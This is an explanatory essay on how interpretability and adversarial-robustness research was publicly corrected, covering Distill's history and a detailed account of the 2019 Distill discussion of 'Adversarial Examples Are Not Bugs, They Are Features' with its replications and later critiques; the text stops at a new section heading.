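# Public corrections and rebuttals of explanatory interpretability articles

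## Distill, the circuits threads and the claim that clear writing exposes errors

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, including which patterns their units respond to and how those units work together. Most of it appears in ordinary conference papers, but a small part appears as explanatory articles, which are research publications written and illustrated so that readers can follow and check the reasoning, often with interactive figures. The best known come from the journal Distill (2017 to 2021) and the Transformer Circuits Thread, which the AI company Anthropic has run since December 2021. Other researchers have since replicated, disputed or corrected several of these articles, and sometimes the authors have corrected their own. Did the clear writing help expose the errors, or would they have been found anyway?

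### The two series

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* in its own pages on 20 March 2017. Both worked at Google Brain, and OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research joined the launch. They complained that existing journals could not carry interactive diagrams, so researchers who made good explanations got little academic credit. Nielsen (2017), also in *Distill*, described the ideal that same day as a single environment combining explanation, code, data and interactive figures.

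Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) is a good example of a Distill article. It explains momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by stepping repeatedly downhill on an error function. A plot at the top has sliders for the step size and the strength of the momentum, and the path down the hill changes as the reader drags them. Longer derivations are in footnotes. The article ends with a request that readers report any mistakes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Distill warned authors on its submission page to expect to spend 100 hours or more on writing and illustrating. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) advised authors to allow about twice the time of a conference paper, and twice again for the review.

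In March 2020, Distill opened a "thread" of short articles on the neurons of one vision network, InceptionV1, and promised critical comments from experts in adjacent fields. Its editors, worn out, put the journal on hiatus in July 2021 (Distill, 2021). Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* took over the format and applied it to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its researchers wrote that they would previously have submitted to Distill but now just put up a website. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's feed, has entries from December 2021 to July 2026. The site also publishes brief "Circuits Updates" between the long articles. In one of these, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, where an error matters less than it would in a finished paper.

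### Basic ideas, with examples

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input). Curves are the standard example. Distill's circuits thread reported neurons that detect curves in every vision model it had explored in detail. A *circuit* is a group of connected features or components that carry out a computation. For example, a curve detector could form a circuit with line detectors in the previous layer, with positive connections from detectors of lines that run along the curve and negative connections from detectors of lines that cut across it.

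In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative readings to zero. If the first two features are present together, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement works as long as features seldom occur together.

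A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that attempts to undo this by learning a large dictionary of features and rewriting a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. In the example, the dictionary would need three entries. Training on many pairs of numbers, with a penalty for using several entries at once, should recover the three directions.

An *attention head* is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. In "Anna lent Ben her bike, and Ben thanked", a head at the last word can fetch the name "Anna" from the first word. *Feature visualisation* is a method for studying vision networks. A program starts from noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the activation of a chosen unit. For a curve detector, the result should be an image full of curves.

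An *adversarial example* is an input changed very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a dog "cat" after no pixel has changed by more than one percent in brightness. People who study adversarial examples use "feature" differently, to mean any function of the input that correlates with the label. A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that helps predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Suppose a speckle too faint for people to see is slightly more common in photographs of cats. A classifier that relies on the speckle will do better on ordinary photographs, but anyone can fool it by adding the speckle to a photograph of a dog.

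### The claim and its rival

The argument for clear writing is that it exposes errors sooner. A clear article states what would count against its claims, more readers can follow and check it, and each check takes less time. If that is right, clear articles should have a shorter *correction time*, which is the time from publication to the first *public correction* of a given claim. A public correction is any published statement, by the authors or others, that the claim was wrong, too broad or badly stated.

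A claim can be clearly written and still be hard to correct. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim about a network's internals is reliably correctable only if it is falsifiable, and for claims meant to help debug a model, that requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. "This neuron detects curves", even with a picture beside it, does not obviously meet these requirements. "Switching this neuron off will hurt the recognition of round objects more than of square ones" comes closer, though the two sentences are equally clear.

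Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition built from individual examples, and that in some cases this had already caused illusory progress. Their case studies were saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, and the study of single neurons, which is close to what the circuits thread did. They accepted intuition as a starting point, provided that researchers then turn it into a falsifiable hypothesis.

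A more general worry is that polish makes readers less critical. Lin and Thornton (2021), in *Fooled by beautiful data*, sampled graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and found in three studies that people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. In a fourth study, which varied beauty and misleadingness separately, beauty affected trust but misleadingness did not. People's failure to trust misleading graphs less is uncomfortable for Distill, though the studies used ordinary charts rather than forty-minute articles for specialists. The effect of beauty may not be universal. Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data*, which is weaker evidence because it is a popular summary of MIT research, reports that people suspected "too beautiful" charts of being advertising and judged default-software graphics honest, if amateurish. *Visualizing Trust* (2025)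 advises that a design that works in one domain may backfire in another.

Even if polish makes the average reader less alert, errors don't necessarily last longer, because only one reader has to notice them. If 1,000 people read a plain paper and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that somebody notices is about 63 percent. If a polished version has ten times as many readers, each half as likely to notice, the chance rises above 99 percent. But this calculation assumes that readers notice mistakes independently, which would be false if an elegant figure misled them all in the same way. It also leaves out whether a reader who notices the mistake tells anyone.

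### What the editors reported in 2018

In August 2018, the editors of Distill (2018) reviewed its first year or so and counted over a million unique readers for 12 papers. Their best evidence that clear writing exposes errors came from one author, Goh. They wrote that while building the momentum diagram, he discovered places where his own thinking was incomplete, specifically that momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways.

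On a simple bowl-shaped error function, the distance to the minimum splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature λ. Plain gradient descent with step size α multiplies the error in each direction by 1 − αλ at every step, so the error shrinks slowly in shallow directions, where λ is small. Momentum of strength β gives each direction a velocity as well as a position. A 2×2 matrix updates the pair at each step, and the eigenvalue with the larger magnitude sets the speed of convergence. Over a wide range of curvatures, both eigenvalues are complex numbers of magnitude √β, whatever λ is, so the error shrinks at the same rate in directions of very different steepness. Someone could plausibly know the formulas and notice this only on seeing the plot.

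The editors also reported on notebooks, pages of code that readers can run and change in the browser without installing anything. Several articles linked each main diagram to a notebook that reproduced it. Over 6,000 readers had opened one, around 3 percent of those who viewed the articles, which implies about 200,000 viewers. Those 6,000 far outnumber the two reviewers whom Goh thanks, but they did not necessarily check the code, and a notebook that reproduces a diagram also reproduces its mistakes until someone changes the code.

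Distill's articles were reviewed and corrected in public on GitHub. Each article had its own repository, where anyone could see the peer reviews and, for the momentum article, every change since publication. Under Distill's rules, readers could raise concerns after publication, and the editors might print a significant one in the article's margin if the author did not address it. In their 2018 editorial, the editors reported that readers had contributed typo corrections, more thorough editing passes and some discussions with the author, but they did not say that errors were found sooner.

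The relevant GitHub records are sparse and mostly concern spelling. Goh's acknowledgements are the most informative. An anonymous reviewer, whose job was to look for errors, pointed out two non-trivial ones in the original manuscript. People who wrote in through GitHub 
found smaller ones. Among them, Osemwaro Pedro spotted an off-by-one error in an equation, and Dan Schmidt corrected numerous typographical and grammatical mistakes.

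At least one error went unnoticed. A footnote gives the size of the complex eigenvalues as 2√β, but it should be √β, because the product of the two eigenvalues equals the determinant of the matrix, which is β. At the opening plot's setting of β = 0.99, the footnote's value would be about 1.99, and the method would diverge. The main text has the right rate, so nothing depends on the footnote, which is probably why nobody caught the mistake.

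The other record is for Distill's 2021 article on multimodal neurons, which respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests* lists nine items from readers. Judging by their titles, six concern spelling or typing errors and one concerns a figure that does not match its text. The other two titles are too vague to classify. All nine items were still open in early 2025, more than three years after readers filed them. Neither article's record gives any sign that serious errors surfaced in the public issue tracker, but two articles are far too few to generalise from, and a reader with a serious objection may well prefer to write a paper about it.

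### Five kinds of response

The word "correction" covers both fixing a comma and showing that a theory is wrong, and people sometimes mistake a successful replication for a correction. Suppose an article claims that a certain neuron detects curves and that every vision model has a similar one.

| Response | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Successful replication | A second team tests the neuron and gets the same result | No error |
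| Clarification | The authors explain that "detects" meant "responds most strongly to", not "responds only to" | Poor wording; the finding stands |
| Narrowing | Large models have such a neuron and small ones do not | The claim was too broad |
| Refutation | The neuron responds to a texture that happened to accompany the curves | The claim was false |
| Correction of a slip | An index in an equation is off by one | A local mistake; the conclusion stands |

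A *replication* is an independent attempt to obtain a published result again, from the authors' code or from the text alone. GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits*, an index of forum posts, lists an open-source replication of Anthropic's note on crosscoders (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds shared features across layers or models) dated 27 October 2024. By RSS Parrot's dates, the note was then two days old. That is quick, but it doesn't measure how fast errors are corrected, because a successful replication corrects nothing and a failed one may only show that the replicator made a mistake. Counting typing errors equally with refutations would also mislead, since one quickly reported typo could give an article a correction time of a few hours.

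### What else came with the clarity

Explanatory articles differ from ordinary papers in more than their prose. Many came with code and data, and a reader with the code can test a badly written paper too. Distill's reviewer worksheet had a single score, from 1 to 5, for how easy the results would be to replicate or falsify. It gave precise explanation, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open source code as examples of what might earn a high score, so the score alone cannot show which of these made the results easy to check.

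The authors and their employers were often famous, so more readers could find a mistake in their articles, and finding one did more for a critic's reputation. Editors sometimes invited critics, as with the comments promised for the circuits thread and Distill's 2019 discussion of a disputed paper on adversarial examples. When a critic's comment appears alongside an article, the correction time is close to zero, but that may be due more to the invitation than to the clarity of the prose.

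The labour behind these articles has the opposite effect. The editors of Distill reported spending as much as 20 to 80 hours mentoring authors on a single article, on top of the authors' own hours. This work removes mistakes before publication, and correction time is counted only from publication. A count of public corrections would therefore omit what Goh learned from his diagram and the two errors his reviewer caught in the manuscript.

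## The 2019 Distill discussion of adversarial examples

On 6 May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers misclassify adversarial examples because they rely on real patterns in their training data that people cannot see. Distill had not published the paper, but made it the subject of its most ambitious attempt to have a claim checked in public. On 6 August, it published six comments on the paper with a reply from its authors.

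### What the paper claimed

Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label. It will use a texture too faint for people to see as readily as ears or tails if the texture predicts the label equally well. Many earlier explanations had treated adversarial examples as malfunctions. For example, a classifier might have learned quirks of a limited training set, or the large number of dimensions in an image might allow odd behaviour. If those explanations were complete, better classifiers might eliminate adversarial examples.

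Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y either +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. E is the average over the data, and δ is a change the attacker is allowed to make.

- A feature is *useful* if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. On average, it points towards the right label.
- A useful feature is *robust* if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. It still points the right way on average after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
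- A useful feature is *non-robust* if it fails that condition even at γ = 0, which means that the attacker can make the average negative.

Suppose a faint speckle that is more common in photographs of cats has an average of 0.3 on the first measure, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 without anyone noticing. The worst case is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the speckle is useful but non-robust. If ear shape has an average of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, the worst case is 0.7, and the feature is robust. Ordinary training uses only the first measure. *Adversarial training*, which fits the classifier to the worst allowed version of each image, discourages reliance on the speckle.

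Ilyas and colleagues also solved exactly a case in which a classifier separates two Gaussian clouds of points. The points in each cloud vary very little in some directions, so a classifier fitted to the data treats a short step in those directions as a large change. The attacker, however, is limited only by the step's ordinary length. They proved that the vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the two measures of distance.

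### Two datasets that look mislabelled

The main experiments tested whether non-robust features alone could teach a network to recognise ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection. The recipe has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
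2. Give each training image a target class that is usually wrong. For the dataset D_rand, choose the target at random. For D_det, use a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Change the image very slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class. The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes small steps towards the target class and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit.
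4. Label the changed image with the target class, and train a new network on nothing but these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on real, unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled "frog". Robust features, by definition, still indicate a dog after the small change. In D_rand, they should therefore be useless for predicting the labels. In D_det, learning from them should make the new network less accurate on real photographs, since a network that learned to label dog shapes "frog" would get real dogs wrong. If the new network does well on real photographs, it must have learned from something other than robust features.

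| Training data | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on real images, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The D_det result is the more striking of the two, despite its lower accuracy, because the new network learned much of the correct pattern even though its training data also contained a consistent wrong one.

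Ilyas and colleagues used D_det to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on it, and those that learned more from it were also easier to fool with examples made for the original network, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar non-robust features.

In a separate experiment, the researchers instead tried to remove non-robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network responded to the two in nearly the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust. This "robust dataset" received much less attention in the discussion than D_rand and D_det, and it has held up less well since.

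### How Distill chose the commentators

Ferenc Huszár, who often blogs about other people's papers, had suggested a discussion article to Distill. Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised this one as an experiment, as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues explain in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). The editors had learned that some of the commentators were already working on the results, and they approached others as experts in the subject. Olah edited the comments and managed the exchanges. Everyone could respond before publication, so readers saw the objections and the answers together.

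The editors worried about replication because researchers have to attack a classifier themselves to show that it is robust, and even careful people can use a weak attack without realising it. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, of OpenAI and Harvard, each wrote their own version of the non-robust experiments. Goh obtained the effect with both D_rand and D_det, and Nakkiran with D_det under two measures of the size of a change. Nakkiran also trained models on the published robust dataset and found that they seemed fairly robust. Both men were sceptical at first, but no replication attempt failed, and Nakkiran reported that the effect was easy to produce and survived many variations.

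These replications succeeded in the sense used earlier and revealed no error, though they did not reproduce the exact figures. Nakkiran's closest equivalent to the 43.7 percent in the table was 33.2 percent, with changes up to five times as large. The replications did rule out a bug in the MIT code as the source of the effect, which matters when a result is this odd.

The commentators knew one another. Goh and Nakkiran thanked each other for technical discussions, both thanked Olah, and Nakkiran credited Olah and Ilya Sutskever with motivating his work. They were a small and unusually capable group, so a paper that interests nobody may not be checked as quickly or thoroughly.

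### Goh: faint robust cues in D_rand

Random labels make robust features uninformative until the attack changes the images. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the attack might add back faint robust cues, and that the new network might learn from them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this could happen. They gave the example of a robust feature with the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its correlation with the label is zero. If the attack can shift the value by 0.1 and always shifts it towards the assigned label, the correlation becomes 0.1. A network that learns this weak correlation will then do well on real photographs, where the feature appears at full strength. In D_det, every cat has the label "dog", and the attack can only lower the value from 1 to 0.9. The feature still indicates a cat,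 so the network learns to associate cat features with the label "dog".

To measure the leakage, Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could prove mathematically that it was robust instead of relying on an attack to test it. He then trained a linear classifier on each dataset using only these ten features and tested it on real images. The classifier trained on D_rand reached 23.5 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the full network. The one trained on D_det reached 6.81 percent, compared with 44 percent for the full network. This is worse than guessing, as expected if robust features in D_det point to the wrong class.

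Goh's figure of 88 percent seems to be a mistake. He worked with CIFAR-10, for which the paper gives a D_rand figure of 63.3 percent. The figure for the simplified ImageNet is 87.9 percent, so he probably read the wrong column. With the correct figure, robust features account for 37 percent of the accuracy instead of 27 percent, which makes his objection stronger. Neither the authors nor the editors corrected the number.

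Goh called his 23.5 percent a weak lower bound, because more complicated robust features could explain more of the accuracy. Similarly, the absence of leakage through ten linear features in D_det does not rule out leakage through others. But D_det's design works against leakage, and Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the D_det result.

After his comment, the D_rand result still holds, but it is not clean evidence for non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this concern had been one of their reasons for making D_det. The paper partly supports them. It describes D_det as the case in which robust features point away from the label, and notes in a footnote that the procedure for D_rand only approximates the ideal of zero correlation. Still, the original table gave readers little reason to trust D_rand less than D_det.

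### Nakkiran: adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) challenged the word "not" in the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. He described two possible worlds, using terms that Ilyas et al. had given him. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit flaws in a particular classifier, which gives weight to patterns that don't help it classify real images. In World 2, they exploit patterns that do help. He argued that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and that the method of attack determines which kind one finds.

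An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. A network trained on many such pictures could learn something true about aeroplanes. Nakkiran wanted an attack that would fool one classifier without adding any blue. An ordinary attack on a classifier f minimises L(f, x, y_targ), the error that f makes if the target class is taken as correct. He minimised this instead:

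L(f, x, y_targ) + E_i[L(f_i, x, y)]

Here y is the true class, and the f_i are ten other networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer. The second averages the errors of the ten other networks and keeps their answers correct. A change that makes networks in general more likely to classify the picture as an aeroplane raises the second term, so the attack tends to avoid it.

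He tried this under an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to any one pixel value, and under an L2 limit, which caps the overall length of the change. He then checked whether the examples fooled a freshly trained network, and repeated the D_det experiment with them. In the table, "shifted labels" are the wrong labels given in training, such as "frog" for a dog.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
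|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the original network almost every time but almost never fooled a new one. Retraining also failed, as a network trained on his examples learned exactly what a person would expect from the labels and called real dogs frogs. The second term of his loss keeps aeroplane features out, but it also rewards evidence for "dog", which may be part of why the retrained networks learned the shifted labels so well. This reservation does not affect his main point, which requires only that such examples exist.

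Nakkiran's other example was a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, and 10 percent of the images are wrongly labelled. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly 0.9. Yet when he trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 percent of them, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. He argued that the network first learns the sensible boundary and later distorts it to fit the wrongly labelled images. The effect requires both the pixel noise and the label noise.

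He did not use the paper's definition of a non-robust feature here because he considered it vacuous. He argued that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that gives identical values on all the real data. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, so saying that a particular one does would give no information about it.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiments but denied that they conflicted with the thesis. They had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs would not get rid of the problem. They also argued that the failed retraining supported their account. Their own results had linked how well adversarial examples transfer between networks to how much a network can learn from them, and Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor gave a network anything useful to learn. When they added his dataset to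 their plot of the five network designs, it fell on the trend line.

Part of the reply fits Nakkiran's data less well. The authors argued that if ordinary attacks leaked only a few non-robust features into D_det, a new network should mostly learn the robust ones, whereas their own networks had done the opposite. Nakkiran's L2 figures agree with them (33.2 percent on true labels against 27.3 percent on shifted labels), but his L-infinity figures show the reverse (23.7 against 40.4). The network trained on the ordinary attack's examples still scored far above chance on true labels. How much a network learns non-robust features over robust ones seems to depend on the attack, and the reply does not address this.

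The change is better described as a narrowing of the claim, although the authors treated it as a clarification. The paper's central statement was that adversarial vulnerability "is a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, without qualification, and the title was just as broad. Nakkiran showed that the statement is false in that form, but he did not refute the weaker version or the D_det result, which he had replicated himself.

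### The other four comments

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offered an alternative explanation for D_rand and D_det. Eric Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to about 63 percent accuracy, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7 percent accuracy on real test images. In a variant, a classifier of handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing then classified real digits with 91 percent accuracy. Wallace concluded that a network's mistakes carry information about the network, and that adversarial changes were not needed for the effect.

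Engstrom and colleagues replied that such information is useful only if the mistakes reflect useful features. If a mediocre network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call a horse in a field a frog, and a new network can learn something true about frogs from that error. Nakkiran's results are a better answer. His examples also carried labels that came from a trained network's mistakes, but a network trained on them did not recover the original classifier, so mistaken labels are not enough by themselves. Wallace's comment does not count as a correction because it offered a competing interpretation and did not show that any claim in the paper was wrong.

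Goh's other comment dealt with the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) considered features that are weighted sums of pixels, f(x) = a·x, scaled to unit variance. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack has a simple form:

E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, ε is the size of the attack, ‖a‖\* measures how far a change of that size can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies over the data. A feature is therefore fragile if the attacker can move it a long way compared with its natural variation. Goh used pictures of trucks and frogs to build useful but non-robust features in two ways. The first combines many weak, fragile features into a strong one, which is close to the original paper's idea. The second mixes one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless one. This mixture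 also meets the definition, though its usefulness and its fragility come from different ingredients.

The authors accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the D_det experiment rules them out. With a mixture, the attack would have flipped only the useless ingredient and left the useful one attached to the wrong label. The new network would then have failed on real images, but it did not. Goh had noticed this himself and was surprised that the experiment made a distinction that the definition did not. This exchange is closest to a clarification, since it exposed a flaw in the formal framework but left the finding intact.

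The remaining comments identified no errors. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that adversarial examples are a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns and fail when conditions change. They wrote that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input are only one such condition, and that a model trained to resist them can handle others, such as fog, less well. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the field needed a broader idea of robustness.

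Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, tested robust networks on repainting one picture in the style of another. An older network, VGG, was known to do this well, while newer designs such as ResNet did it badly. Nakano replaced an ordinary ResNet with an adversarially trained one, changed nothing else, and got much better pictures. He doubted that robustness explained VGG's success, because another old network, AlexNet, was more robust than VGG but reportedly bad at the task. The original authors corrected this last premise with new experiments, which showed that AlexNet does work if one uses its early layers. Those layers, like VGG's, are nearly as robust as the early layers of the robust ResNet.

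### What the authors conceded, and what the conference reviewers had asked

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples result purely from the dataset. They promised to make both "non-claims" explicit in the paper. They noted that some network designs might be unable to learn useful non-robust features even if the data contain them. They also thanked Nakkiran for pointing out that the first claim was a natural misreading of the paper, whose title includes the words "Not Bugs".

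They quickly kept the promise with a revised version, dated 12 August 2019, which has new footnotes, a remark and acknowledgements that cite Nakkiran and Goh. The text of the conference version, *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, is also more careful, and describes adversarial changes as something that *can* arise from useful features. But the title did not change, and the abstract still attributes adversarial examples directly to non-robust features, a claim that Nakkiran had disproved.

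The same paper also went through ordinary peer review at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which allows an unusual comparison with the Distill discussion. The authors' answers show what the reviewers asked. One reviewer asked about the assumptions behind the robust dataset. Another wanted clearer explanations and step-by-step algorithms for all four datasets, thought the Gaussian example was too simple, and objected that the definition of a feature did not cover some complicated cases. A third asked whether the images in the robust dataset were less varied than the originals, and how the results depended on the size of the adversarial changes. The authors replied that they had not formally studied the last point, but that accuracy rises from zero as the changes grow and then levels off.

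The NeurIPS reviews overlap with the Distill discussion on the definition of a feature, which Goh, Nakkiran and one reviewer all found inadequate. Judging by the answers, no reviewer raised the leakage of robust features into D_rand or asked whether one could make adversarial examples that teach a network nothing. Those were the two points that changed how people should read the paper, and both took new experiments to establish. The reviewers seem to have examined the manuscript, as reviewers normally do, while Goh and Nakkiran rebuilt the study and then looked for flaws in it. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) "a very good paper" and said all the reviewers had agreed on its merits early. It urged the authors to make the changes they had promised, including those that had led one reviewer to raise their score.

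### How far the case supports clear writing

The paper under discussion was a conventional PDF with static figures. Its prose was clear and its thesis memorable, but it was not an explanatory article and had no interactive figure showing how D_rand leaks. Distill's style of presentation was therefore not the reason the objections appeared within three months.

Other causes are easier to see. The MIT team had released code, models and datasets, which Engstrom and colleagues wrote had helped the replications significantly. People were already discussing the paper intensely on social media and in reading groups. Distill had asked for comments, offered to publish them, and provided an editor to manage the exchange. The team also filled gaps in the text through private conversation. Nakkiran thanked them for details of their experimental setup, and they gave him the description of the two worlds,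 which is probably the clearest statement of what was at stake.

The title was short and quotable, but if anything it got in the way, because it was broader than what the authors later said they meant. A duller title would have left less to rebut, though it might also have drawn no rebuttal. This title may well have sped up the correction by giving Nakkiran a definite claim to contradict.

When Distill's editors suspended the journal in July 2021, they wrote that, in their experience with discussion articles, reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" on a review if it matters to the community and counts as a scientific contribution. They doubted that ordinary peer review was effective at catching errors, and suggested concentrating on important and controversial papers. They gave no figures for their impression of reviewers' effort, but it fits the 2019 discussion, in which some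 commentators spent weeks on experiments. The editors attributed this effort to the paper's importance and the recognition given to reviewers, and did not mention how well the paper was written.

The editors' reasons for stopping had little to do with error correction. They no longer believed that a proper journal would win academic credit for unconventional articles, because they thought open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and a journal didn't persuade the others. The main obstacle to such articles was the effort and rare mix of skills they required. The editors also had conflicting roles, since they might coach an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. When they published their own work, some critics saw it as corrupt. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, which avoids a journal's delays but leaves no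 editor to organise a discussion.

### How the thesis has fared since

The most direct challenge came in 2023, when Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can be useful for training with labels and useless otherwise. For example, a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a cat would predict the label perfectly but wouldn't help a network learn anything about cats. To test this, they built robust and non-robust datasets by the 2019 method and used them in three kinds of training without labels, in which a network learns to match different views of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of what the network had learned.

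Each dataset's score is its accuracy divided by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images. On a small version of ImageNet, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 with labelled training but only 0.074 when the network learned by matching views. The robust dataset scored 0.880 and 0.775. In the worst of the four kinds of training, the non-robust dataset scored 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and the robust one 0.791. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, yet the robust features carried over well to other kinds of training. The use of labels therefore doesn't by itself explain why the non-robust features carried over poorly.

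Ilyas and colleagues defined "useful" by correlation with the label and presented adversarial vulnerability as a consequence of labelled training. Their 2019 result still holds on those terms, but Li and colleagues narrowed the claim again by showing that such features are much less general than the word "features" suggests.

Their findings about the robust dataset are more damaging. They tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks, and found only limited robustness with labelled training and hardly any with the other kinds of training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an ordinary network trained on the robust dataset kept 2.0 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. They traced the gap to non-robust features that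 remain in the dataset. Part of the difference from the 2019 results may come from how attack size was measured, because both later tests used the L-infinity limit, while the original experiments relied mainly on L2.

The editors had warned in 2019 that a weak attack can make a classifier look robust. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" had used several attacks, and Nakkiran had trained a classifier on the same robust dataset and found it reasonably robust. The weakness in this result took more than four years to come out, even though a dozen able people had discussed the paper in depth. The objections to D_rand and to the word "not" took three months. The discussion was quick where somebody had a specific suspicion and tested it with an experiment, but no comment was devoted to the robust dataset.

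Later work has supported Nakkiran's view that some adversarial examples are bugs and others are features. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the D_rand and D_det results, as well as Nakkiran's failed retraining. They also measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. For every successful attack on a network, they checked how much it changed the average output of four other networks trained in the same way. A large change suggests that the attack altered real features of the data, while almost no change suggests a flaw in the attacked network. A sizeable share of the examples exploited such flaws when the perturbations were very small, but most exploited non-robust features when the perturbations were larger.

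Adversarial examples made by Nakkiran's method, which exploit flaws rather than non-robust features, were also easy to disrupt. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, the network still gave the attacker's answer 95 percent of the time. With Nakkiran's examples, it returned to the correct answer about 86 percent of the time. Adversarial training protected networks against both kinds, especially Nakkiran's, so it does more than teach them to ignore non-robust features.

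Other researchers have extended the idea. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it to medical images, where it matters whether a diagnosis rests on patterns that a doctor can see. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard models on those images. If so, a pattern can be useful on average but harmful on particular images. The 2019 definition allows this because it treats usefulness only as an average.

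A rival explanation from interpretability research is that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, which lets an attacker combine many small interferences between features into a large error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers four lines of evidence for this. The weakness would then come from how the network packs information and need not correspond to any useful pattern in the pictures. This explanation still has to account for why a network trained only on D_det, with every label wrong, can recognise real photographs.

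## Replications and comments printed with the article

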